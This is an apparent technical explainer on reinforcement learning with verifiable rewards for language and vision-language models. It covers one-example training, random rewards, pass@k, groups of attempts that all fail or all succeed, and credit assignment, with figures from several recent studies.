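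Training on one problem worked as well as training on 1,209, but it didn't reduce the computation needed. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight attempts at each copy, or 1,024 attempts. Over about 2,000 steps, the model made about two million attempts at the same problem. The method is very efficient in the number of problems it uses but not in the number of attempts, and Wang and colleagues say it may need even more computation than ordinary training.

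They chose the problem by training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training. The choice mattered little. Most of the problems they tried raised the MATH-500 score by about 28 points or more, and the gains extended to branches of mathematics that the problem didn't cover.

The algebra problem asks for the speed of the wind on a sail, and the untrained model could already do almost all of it. The only difficult step was finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The reference answer was 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong answer, but changing it to 12.7 made little difference. Two other wrong reference answers were also tested. The MATH-500 score reached 57.0% with 4, which the model could learn to give, and 64.4% with 929725, which it never gave. If the model never gives the reference answer, every attempt scores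 0 and it learns nothing from the outcomes. The improvement with 929725 must therefore have come from elsewhere, probably from an extra term in the training objective that encourages varied output. That term alone raised the score to 63.4% in 20 steps.

Much of the improvement came from giving answers in a form the verifier could parse. The untrained model put its answer in the required box in only 60% of MATH-500 responses, and about 40% of responses ended in repetition. Rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, produced 29 of the 37.6 points gained by training on 1,209 problems, and only the other 8.6 points required rewarding correct answers.

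For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one worked example in the prompt raised the MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached after training on the same problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training which claims to improve reasoning should at least beat this kind of prompting, since prompting needs no training. Training on one problem beats the prompted model by 3.8 points, compared with 28 points over the model without the worked example.

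The effect also depends on the model. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from a different family, training on one problem raised the MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, while training on all 1,209 raised it only to 43.2%. Repetition was much rarer in this model to begin with, at about 2% of responses, so there was less of it to fix.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the result to other subjects. Training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved the model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and a synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked better. The closest visual parallel is the few-shot detection experiment in *Visual-RFT++*, which used eight training images for each kind of object.

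### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the information from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, with five rewards.

| What earned a score of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
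| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about the right answer, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from it. The 21.4 points must have come from something the model had already learned. The number of bits in the rewards therefore doesn't limit how far a test score can rise.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code in its responses. Before training, it did this in 65% of responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training on random rewards, it used code in 95.6% of its responses. Making the untrained model begin its responses by stating that it would use Python raised its score to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct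 from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model lacked the skill of solving problems with code it could not run.

It is less clear why random rewards would favour any habit, since they push each response up as often as down and the updates should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the bias to *clipping*, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while a token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96. The limit therefore leaves more room to raise the probability of tokens the model already favours. When the researchers removed clipping, the use of code no longer rose steadily, and accuracy drifted up or down by chance.

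Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model's output less varied, which doesn't in itself make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues found that Llama models improved little or got worse.

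Another possibility is that the model had seen the test during pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of the text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On a test the models hadn't seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The original experiments also support this explanation. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

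These explanations can all be partly true. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. Shao and colleagues say in their revised abstract of February 2026 that large gains on Qwen models can occur without real improvement in ability.

Even given these results, correct rewards may do more than bring out old habits. When Shao and colleagues used correct rewards, the model's use of code rose at first, then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate. They take this as a sign that the model was learning something beyond those habits.

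### Does the model gain new abilities?

A rise in the average score can mean that a model solves new problems, or that it solves the same problems more reliably. Researchers try to tell these apart with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a task with pass rate $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

In practice, researchers sample $n$ attempts at each task, count the $c$ successes, and estimate pass@k as $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the probability that $k$ attempts chosen at random from the $n$ include a success. They then average the estimates over all the tasks in a test.

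Suppose a model has a pass rate of 0.1 on each of two tasks, and training raises one rate to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0. The average chance of solving a task in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 10% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) falls from 99.9% to 50%.

Yang Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in 2025. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models caught up at large $k$. They concluded that current training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

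Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found much the same in Qwen3-4B-Base, another text-only model. They trained it with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, using 512 attempts per problem.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After training | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |

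Equal scores at 256 attempts don't prove the two models have the same abilities. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right with probability 0.001, and 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but some of the successes at large $k$ are probably lucky answers from faulty reasoning.

It is just as hard to show that a model has gained a new ability. If the base model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, its pass rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). A trained model that regularly solves the problem has become much more reliable, but its base model might have solved it with more attempts.

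Other researchers have reached different conclusions from Yue and colleagues. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundaries, and Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued that models can learn new skills by combining old ones. Charlie Zhang and colleagues take a position in between. According to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), Zhang's group found real gains only on problems that were difficult for the base model but not out of its reach.

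The information argument is compatible with both sides. At a pass rate of 0.0001, an outcome carries only 0.0015 bits, so a short run will teach the model almost nothing about that task. But if practice on easier tasks raises the pass rate to 0.01, each outcome carries 55 times as much information. Over a long run, the model could learn tasks it almost never solved at the start, even though each step only reinforces something it already does occasionally, so results from short runs can't rule out what Liu and colleagues describe.

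The same limit applies to how a multimodal model reads images. If the model doesn't read the March bar correctly in any of its attempts, the reward has no correct reading to reinforce. The pass@k results above come from text-only models, so they don't show how often this happens.

### A few tokens in every hundred

Comparing the two models token by token shows more directly what training changes. Akgül and colleagues compared three text-only base models with four trained versions of them. Each base model wrote solutions to the MATH-500 problems, and the team checked at each token whether the trained version would have preferred a different one. This happened at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. The token the trained version preferred was nearly always among the base model's top five, and on average it ranked about second.

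They then had each base model write the solutions again, replacing its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, which they present as evidence that these few choices cause the whole improvement. However, both models always picked their most probable token in this test, so replacing every token on which the two disagreed had to produce the trained model's exact response, and therefore the same accuracy.

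Zhang and colleagues ran a more informative version, in which the result could differ from the trained model's own response. They used the trained model's top token wherever it differed from the base model's, and sampled every other token from the base model. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. Accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. This gain is 90.5% of the trained model's improvement (95% interval 77% to 109%).

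The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%, a surprisingly large effect for one word. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" into the base model's responses lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. About three quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful responses were ordinary changes of wording. Success seems to depend on making the right choice at the right moment, which a simple rule doesn't capture.

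The change is also less sparse than it appears from the 4% figure. The combined responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, almost twice as long as the base model's, so roughly 250 tokens per response came from the trained model. Each of these influenced everything the base model wrote afterwards. Zhang and colleagues had to run the full trained model at every step to find out where to intervene and what to write.

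The combination produced more varied responses than the trained model. Within 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The result suggests that a model can keep most of the benefit of training while losing less variety. It doesn't show that training created new solutions, because the combination is neither of the two original models.

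If the useful change is so small, a developer might be able to make it with much less training. Akgül and colleagues tested this idea with a method called ReasonMaxxer. The base model attempts each of 150 problems 20 times, and the method keeps 50 problems on which the model had both successes and failures. Training then raises the probability of tokens from successful attempts and lowers that of tokens from failed ones, but only where the base model was uncertain. Elsewhere, a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

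On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised the MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 50.2%, compared with 49.6% for a published model trained with GRPO. Training cost about $4, compared with an estimated $200 for the GRPO model. On Qwen2.5-7B it reached 70.6%, between two published models at 65.6% and 73.2%. The 3,000 scored attempts carry at most 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, which is less than a short paragraph of text. The team also used a small validation set to choose settings. When they trained the smaller model on successful attempts only, it reached 39.8%, so the failures contributed about half of the improvement.

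Akgül and colleagues' method samples attempts from the model, checks their answers and weights the tokens by GRPO's advantage. Although they describe it as free of reinforcement learning, it is closer to a single round of reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attempts. Its success suggests that repeated rounds add little on these tests.

Any estimate of how much of this improvement is better reasoning depends on how well each team measured the untrained model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Akgül and colleagues report an untrained MATH-500 score of 37.4%, while Shao and colleagues report 49.4% and Wang and colleagues 51.0%. ReasonMaxxer raised the score to 67.4%, which is below the 75.4% that Wang and colleagues got by putting one worked example in the prompt. The teams used different prompts and evaluation code, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But their measurements of the same untrained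 model differ by almost 14 points, about half the size of the gains they were trying to explain.

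## What happens when every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds?

If the attempts in a group all fail or all succeed, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, so the group provides no training signal about right and wrong answers. That signal comes only from *mixed groups*, which contain at least one success and one failure.

If a model has pass rate $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts, they all succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Every other result is a mixed group, so

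$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | Mixed group, 8 attempts | Mixed group, 32 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 34% | 81% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 97% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 28% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 2,995 |

On hard tasks, larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts needed to get a mixed group, one with both successes and failures. When the pass rate $p$ is low, a group of $G$ attempts has roughly a $Gp$ chance of being mixed, so a group four times as large is about four times as likely to be. It also takes four times as many attempts, so the model still makes about $1/p$ attempts for each mixed group, or about 1,000 at a pass rate of 0.001.

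A model can score 50% on a dataset without producing any mixed groups, if it solves half the tasks every time and never solves the other half. Mixed groups become rarer as training proceeds. In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) found that the share of tasks that gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B a usable signal fell from about 40% to below 20% within 256 updates.

### Failures that begin with the image

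To answer a question about an image, the model has to read the image correctly, with probability $s$, and then reason correctly, with probability $q$. Its pass rate is about $sq$, ignoring lucky guesses. Suppose the bars in the sales chart are so small that the model reads them correctly only 2% of the time, while its arithmetic is right 95% of the time. The pass rate is then 1.9%, and a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures 14% of the time. Perfect arithmetic would raise that 14% only to 15%, while reading the bars correctly half the time would raise it to 99%.

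Random sampling can't always produce a correct reading of the image, because the attempts differ only in the text the model generates and all start from the same visual tokens. If the encoder has lost a detail, the model can only guess at it unless it can process the image again.

In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026) let models request enlarged crops before answering questions about small objects in large, cluttered images. Even so, in the first 50 training steps, every attempt was wrong in 38.0% of groups of attempts for Qwen3-VL-8B and 44.1% for the smaller Gemma4-E4B. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the hardest test questions rose from 42.5% to 53.8% in ten steps, then fell to 50.0% by step 200.

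The team used GPT-6.1 to sort the failures by cause, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 96% of them. In 75% of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures and 85% of Gemma4-E4B's, the model had given up or answered before it had enough evidence, so many failures that look like poor perception come from stopping too early.

### How easier tasks open up harder ones

Training on easier tasks can greatly raise the pass rate on harder ones. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right with probability 0.7, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. It solves 17% of five-step problems but only 0.08% of 20-step ones. If training on the short problems raises the probability per step to 0.9, the pass rate on the long ones rises to 12%, and the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures rises from 0.6% to 65%.

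Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, study a small, idealised model that must apply a list of operations, in order, to a starting state. The reward depends only on the final state. They prove that REINFORCE learns short lists, but that beyond a critical length the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small.

Mixing lengths solves this if no length is too many times longer than the one before. The model then starts to learn the next length while the current one still gives it a signal. Huang and colleagues call this an *implicit curriculum*, because nobody has to put the tasks in order. If the gaps are large, progress stops for a long time and then resumes with a sudden jump. They saw a similar pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers. Models improved steadily when trained on a full range of lengths,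 but when the range had gaps, they went long periods without improving on the longer multiplications, and sometimes never improved.

The proof assumes that the model can already perform each operation perfectly and only has to learn which one comes next. It also assumes that a wrong sequence almost never leads to the right answer. Many image questions violate both. A model that misreads the bars in a chart lacks one of the operations, and on a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

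Experiments with text-only models suggest that easier examples can help when every attempt fails. Prakash and Buvanesh studied a graph-search task that their model never solved. Dense rewards, incentives for variety and finer credit assignment all failed to get learning started, but adding easier examples to the training set eventually worked. The easier tasks probably have to be closely related to the hard ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that on hard coding problems, adding loosely related families of tasks can fail to help, and that a breakthrough on one problem can take hundreds or thousands of training steps.

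### How long an attempt can run

A limit on the length of an attempt can also turn successes into failures. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compare the token limit $H$ with the average number of tokens $T$ that the model needs to reach a correct answer:

$$\xi = \frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

The *relative budget* is the token limit divided by the average number of tokens the model needs. If the model needs 4,000 tokens on average and the limit is 6,000, the relative budget is 1.5. When it is far below 1, almost every attempt runs out of tokens, and the number of attempts needed for learning grows without bound. Learning is most efficient when the relative budget is around 1. Far above 1, learning remains stable, but each round of training brings a smaller improvement.

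The team measured the learning signal in three small text-only models on mathematics problems. The signal nearly vanished below a relative budget of 0.8 and was strongest between about 1.5 and 2. When they trained two of the models with GRPO under different limits, accuracy rose sharply around a relative budget of 1 and levelled off above about 1.5.

However, the theory uses a reward that is higher for faster solutions, so attempts in a group can still get different scores when they all succeed. With a pass-or-fail reward, their scores would all be the same, and Wachi and colleagues leave that case open.

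The theory also covers only tasks with a finite average solution time. Taken literally, this excludes any task on which some attempts would never reach the answer, however long they ran. For example, a model might misread a chart and then reason carefully from the misreading. More tokens won't help unless the model uses them to check the image again.

### Rewards for partial progress

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how far a more informative reward can make up for a low pass rate. They first trained text-only models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the exact words. Training raised Qwen2-7B's success rate from 3.5% to 99.9% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts, before or after training. When the reward instead measured how close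 the text was to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem. For the partial-credit reward, another model checked for five steps of a known solution. To vary the starting point, they fine-tuned one copy of the model towards the correct answer and another away from it.

| Starting model | Before training | Pass-or-fail reward | Partial credit |
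|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense, accurate reward can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows. Training raised the unmodified model's success rate from 3.9% to 92.2%, but that model already solved the problem in about 5 of 128 attempts before training. The copy that started at zero earned increasing partial credit, up to an average reward of about 0.6, but never got the answer. The team also trained and tested the model on the same problem, using a reward written for that problem. A reward this precise would be hard to produce for thousands of tasks, and process rewards have other problems.

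### Dropping and replaying groups

The simplest remedy is to discard uniform groups. DAPO, a method for text-only models that Qiying Yu and colleagues published in 2025, keeps sampling tasks until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Uniform groups add nothing to the policy gradient, so replacing them with mixed ones makes the amount of signal in each update steadier. If only 20% of groups are mixed, as happened with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the model must make five times as many attempts as it trains on. Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty beforehand reduces this waste, but pass rates change as the model learns.

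Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with DAPO, using eight attempts per task. DAPO averaged 39.4% on six mathematics tests, and GRPO averaged 37.3%. DAPO also changes the clipping limits and the averaging over tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. Filtering also doesn't help with the hardest tasks, because it discards them.

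Wang and colleagues fill the gaps in the batch with old attempts. Their method, Selective Sample Replay, stores attempts from mixed groups along with their advantages. When a new batch contains uniform groups, it replaces them with stored attempts, drawing attempt $j$ with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{|A_j|^{\alpha}}{\sum_k |A_k|^{\alpha}}.$$

In a group with one success and seven failures, the success's advantage is seven times the size of each failure's. With $\alpha = 1$, the method therefore replays the success seven times as often as each failure, so successes and failures each make up half of the replayed samples. The even split holds for any mixed group because its advantages sum to zero.

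The finished 72-billion-parameter model scored 80.4% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, compared with 74.8% for the model it started from. This gain is not due to replay alone, because training also used a second technique, which prompts the model to rethink some of its responses and fine-tunes it on those that reach the correct answer.

*AVATAR* (2025) applies replay to questions about video with sound, mixing high-scoring and low-scoring attempts in each batch. Its accuracy reward reached 0.80 after 1,600 distinct attempts, while GRPO did not reach that level with 8,000. That is at least four fifths less sampling, but some of the difference may come from the extra weight the method gives to tokens where the model plans or combines evidence.

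Replayed attempts and their advantages come from an older version of the model, so they become a less accurate guide as the model changes. Replay also provides no mixed groups for a task the model has never solved.

### Keeping rare solutions

Mixed groups have a drawback too, since they reinforce only the successes that happen to appear in them. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, nearly always by one method, but uses a second correct method in 1% of its attempts. Write $\tau$ for that 1%. The chance that a group is mixed but leaves out the second method is

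$$(1-\tau)^G - (p-\tau)^G - (1-p)^G.$$

The first term is the chance that no attempt uses the second method. The other two remove the cases in which every attempt succeeds by the first method or every attempt fails. The result is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 28% for groups of 128. It is lower for very small groups because their attempts often all succeed or all fail, which changes nothing, and for very large groups because they usually include the rare method. The group sizes in common use are close to the worst case, and each update from a mixed group without the second method can make that method less likely.

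Plyusov and colleagues shrink the updates on easy tasks by multiplying all the advantages in a group by $(1 - X/G)^{\gamma}$, where $X$ is the number of successes in the group's $G$ attempts. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a group with one success in eight keeps 94% of its update, and a group with seven keeps 35%. This takes no extra attempts.

| Qwen2.5-7B, average of six mathematics tests | pass@1 | pass@256 |
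|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, 2 attempts per task | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, 8 attempts per task | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, 32 attempts per task | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, 8 attempts per task | 38.6% | 70.3% |

F-GRPO matches the pass@256 of GRPO with a quarter of the attempts. But its pass@256 of 70.3% is almost the same as the untrained model's, so the method preserved the range of problems the model could solve without extending it. The improvement over GRPO appeared in all nine combinations of model and training method tested on mathematics, all of them text-only.

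### Warm starts, hints and feedback

None of these methods helps with a task that the model never solves. Training on such a task requires supplying a first success or making one more likely. One option is a *warm start*, which means supervised fine-tuning on correct responses before reinforcement learning begins. The policy gradient multiplies a correct response's log-probability gradient by the response's probability, which may be 0.0001, while supervised fine-tuning uses the same gradient without this scaling.

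Prakash and Buvanesh found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts helped on their graph-search task, but this requires a stronger model that can solve the task. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) instead combines reasoning from the model being trained with expert solutions already in the training data, then trains on the result.

Another option is to put a hint in the prompt. *QuestA* (2025) adds part of a worked solution to mathematics problems, and *POPE* (2026) uses part of a known solution to guide attempts at hard problems. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), the model generates the hints itself. If a hint raises the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.1, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures rises from 0.8% to 57%. But the model won't have the hint when people use it, so the method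 works only if what it learns carries over to questions without hints. With images, a hint can also give away what the model should learn to see. Stating the heights of the bars would make the sales question easy, but the model would get no practice in reading them.

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model help only when all eight attempts in a group fail. GPT-4o reads the failed attempts and writes a short note on what went wrong and how to fix it. The model then makes eight new attempts with the note in its context. If some succeed and some fail, GRPO trains the model on them. If all succeed, a separate objective trains it to prefer them to the failed attempts. If all fail, the process repeats once more, and if the third group also fails, the model stays unchanged.

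| Average of eight text-only tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| Critique-GRPO, which also uses written feedback | 42.8% | 63.7% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

Most of the benefit remains without a stronger model's advice. When an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B wrote the notes, the trained model reached 65.6%, about three fifths of the way from GRPO to the full result. Notes from the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B gave 61.3%, no better than GRPO. With this method, a hard task can take 24 attempts instead of eight, plus the feedback. Li and colleagues compare the methods over the same number of training steps, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

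### Trying again

Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed spending more attempts on unsolved tasks in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs by Never Giving Up* (2026). Sarch and colleagues adapted the method to their visual search tasks. When no attempt in a group was fully correct, their version had a 50% chance of generating eight more. If 38% of groups fail, one round of this adds about a fifth to the total number of attempts.

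The paper's own method, Persistent Exploration, continues the failed attempt instead. It deletes the wrong answer and the reasoning just before it but keeps the crops the model has already received. It then inserts a sentence about needing to inspect a different region and forces the model to request another crop. It repeats this until the answer is right or the attempt reaches its limit. Between 18% and 29% of failed attempts recovered. The share of groups with no correct attempt fell from 38.0% to 23.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 44.1% to 25.5% for Gemma4-E4B.

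Two additions let the model do this without a verifier. Training penalises the deleted answers and teaches the model to judge whether to accept an answer or try again. At test time, the model uses this judgment to decide whether to continue the search.

| Qwen3-VL-8B on VisualProbe | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with zoom | 42.5% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 62.7% |
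| The same model, forced to use every turn | 52.8% | 62.3% |
| Never Give Up (fresh attempts) | 59.4% | 68.0% |
| Persistent Exploration | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| Without the penalty on deleted answers | 65.1% | 67.8% |
| Without training to accept or retry | 64.2% | 66.6% |

Forcing the ordinary model to keep looking at test time made little difference, so the benefit comes from training. On hard questions, continuing did better than starting afresh even without one of the additions. Over all questions, it led by 2.3 points, but removing either addition eliminated that lead. The team that reported these figures developed one of the two methods, though it tried three learning rates for each. Persistent Exploration also raised Gemma4-E4B's score on hard questions to 40.6%, compared with 27.4% for ordinary training.

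Work on text-only models supports the same conclusion. *ReAPO* (2026) gives each failed response a retry that takes the failure into account, since independent attempts often repeat the same mistake. According to *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), every attempt in a group can also fail because the model keeps using the wrong strategy when it is capable of a better one. When guided to switch, the model solved 26% of the problems it had failed at first, compared with 17% for GRPO.

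Even a correct attempt doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to solve a problem. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that many hard problems stayed unsolved after training even though the model had produced correct attempts at them. Existing methods for adjusting sampling and optimisation didn't help. The gradients from these problems had little in common with those from other problems, which suggests that the model represents these problems poorly and that learning to solve others doesn't help with them.

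## Which part of a long attempt earned the reward?

An attempt can contain hundreds of good and bad decisions, but an outcome reward gives it only one score. Working out how much each decision contributed to that score is the problem of *credit assignment*. GRPO does not solve it, because it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

Suppose that on the sales question the model reads the March bar correctly half the time and the January bar five times in nine, and subtracts correctly nine times in ten. If we ignore lucky answers, its pass rate is 1/2 × 5/9 × 9/10 = 0.25. In one attempt it reads both bars correctly, as 40 and 25, but then gives the difference as 25. A natural measure of each step's contribution is the change it makes to the chance of success.

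| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Credit for the step | GRPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads March as 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.58 |
| Reads January as 25 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 | −0.58 |
| Subtracts and gets 25 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.58 |

The credits add up to −0.25, which is the attempt's score (0) minus the pass rate (0.25). Both readings deserve positive credit, but GRPO makes them less likely, along with the faulty subtraction.

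Over many attempts this error averages out. Half of the attempts that read March correctly go on to succeed, so a correct reading gets an average advantage of 0.5 × 1.73 − 0.5 × 0.58, or about +0.58, while a misreading always gets −0.58. Spreading the score evenly therefore makes the training signal noisy but still correct in direction on average. Because of the noise, small effects take many attempts to detect. If a step raises the pass rate from 0.50 to 0.51, it takes about 20,000 attempts with the step and 20,000 without it to distinguish the effect from chance.

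### When one score is nearly enough

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how many more attempts a learner needs if it sees only the total reward and not the reward for each step. The answer depends on *coverability*, which measures how well one fixed mixture of experience can represent everything the candidate policies might do:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\ \max_{h,\,\pi,\,s,\,a}\ \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

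Here $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the share of that pair in the mixture. Coverability is low when all the policies pass through mostly the same situations. For attempts of $H$ steps, the team's algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total reward after about $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, where $d$ reflects the number of parameters to learn. This is about $H$ times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with a reward at every step. On a 20-step task, that would mean about 20 times as many attempts, which is a large difference in practice even though theorists regard the two as almost equivalent.

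Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a similar result for a fixed collection of past attempts. Their method estimates step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then treats those estimates as real rewards. This works because the same step appears in many attempts alongside different steps. If the collection covers the relevant situations well, learning from totals alone requires more data than learning from step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

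A learner that collects its own attempts can get stuck if it estimates the step rewards separately in this way. Chen and colleagues give an example with two steps, in which only the choice at the second step matters. The first step is worth 0.20, and the second is worth 0.20 with action A and 0.19 with action B. If the learner has tried only B, it has seen only totals of 0.39. Those totals also fit a wrong estimate, in which the first step is worth 0, A is worth 0.38 and B is worth 0.39. Under that estimate B looks better, so the learner never tries A and never corrects the estimate. The team's algorithm avoids this by choosing the rewards and the predicted values together, favoring optimistic combinations.

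Learning from outcome rewards can take exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards when the rewards of different steps cancel out. Chen and colleagues construct a task in which the learner must find a hidden direction in a space of $d$ dimensions. The first step's reward rises as the guess gets closer to the target, and the second step's reward falls by the same amount. An unrelated guess earns 0.33 + 0.33, and a guess partway to the target earns 0.50 + 0.17, so both total 0.67. Only the exact direction earns more, at 0.78. A learner that sees both rewards can tell how close each guess was and needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. A learner that sees only the total has to try the directions almost one by one, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. Searching a huge photograph for one small sign is similar if looking just beside the sign earns the same reward as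 looking in the wrong corner.

These theorems compare two ways of reporting the same rewards. RLVR usually has no hidden step rewards, because the verifier checks only the final answer, so any score for an earlier step is an estimate. Jia and colleagues show that the advantage function of any policy, meaning the change each step makes to that policy's expected result, can serve as an optimal process reward. Using the expected result after the step, without subtracting the expected result before it, can lead to a worse policy.

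### Measuring the chance of success midway

PPO's second model, often called a *critic*, estimates the chance of success from each point in an attempt, so in principle it could fill in the whole table for the sales question. But a critic may distinguish good responses from bad ones and still miss how the chance of success changes within a response. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls this problem value flattening. If the critic predicts 0.25 throughout the failed attempt, PPO assigns all the blame to the end.

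*VinePPO* (2024) replaces the critic with direct measurement. It stops an attempt at an intermediate point, lets the model finish it several times from there, and takes the share of successes as the value of that point. As *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) sets out, the advantage of a step $c_i$ is the value after it minus the value before it:

$$\hat{A}(c_i) = \hat V(c_1,\dots,c_i) - \hat V(c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}).$$

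The extra continuations are used only to measure value, not to train the model. Nine continuations from each of nine evenly spaced points would take about as many tokens as 40 full attempts. The measured credit for reading the March bar would still be uncertain, at 0.25 ± 0.22, and reducing that error to 0.08 would take 64 continuations per point.

Branching also needs a way to return to the same point. For a question about an image, the program only has to give the model the same image and partial response again. But a website may have changed, and a real robot would have to put every object back. Branching doesn't help when all the continuations fail, because every difference in reward is then zero. This is why finer credit assignment couldn't get learning started on the graph-search task that Prakash and Buvanesh studied.

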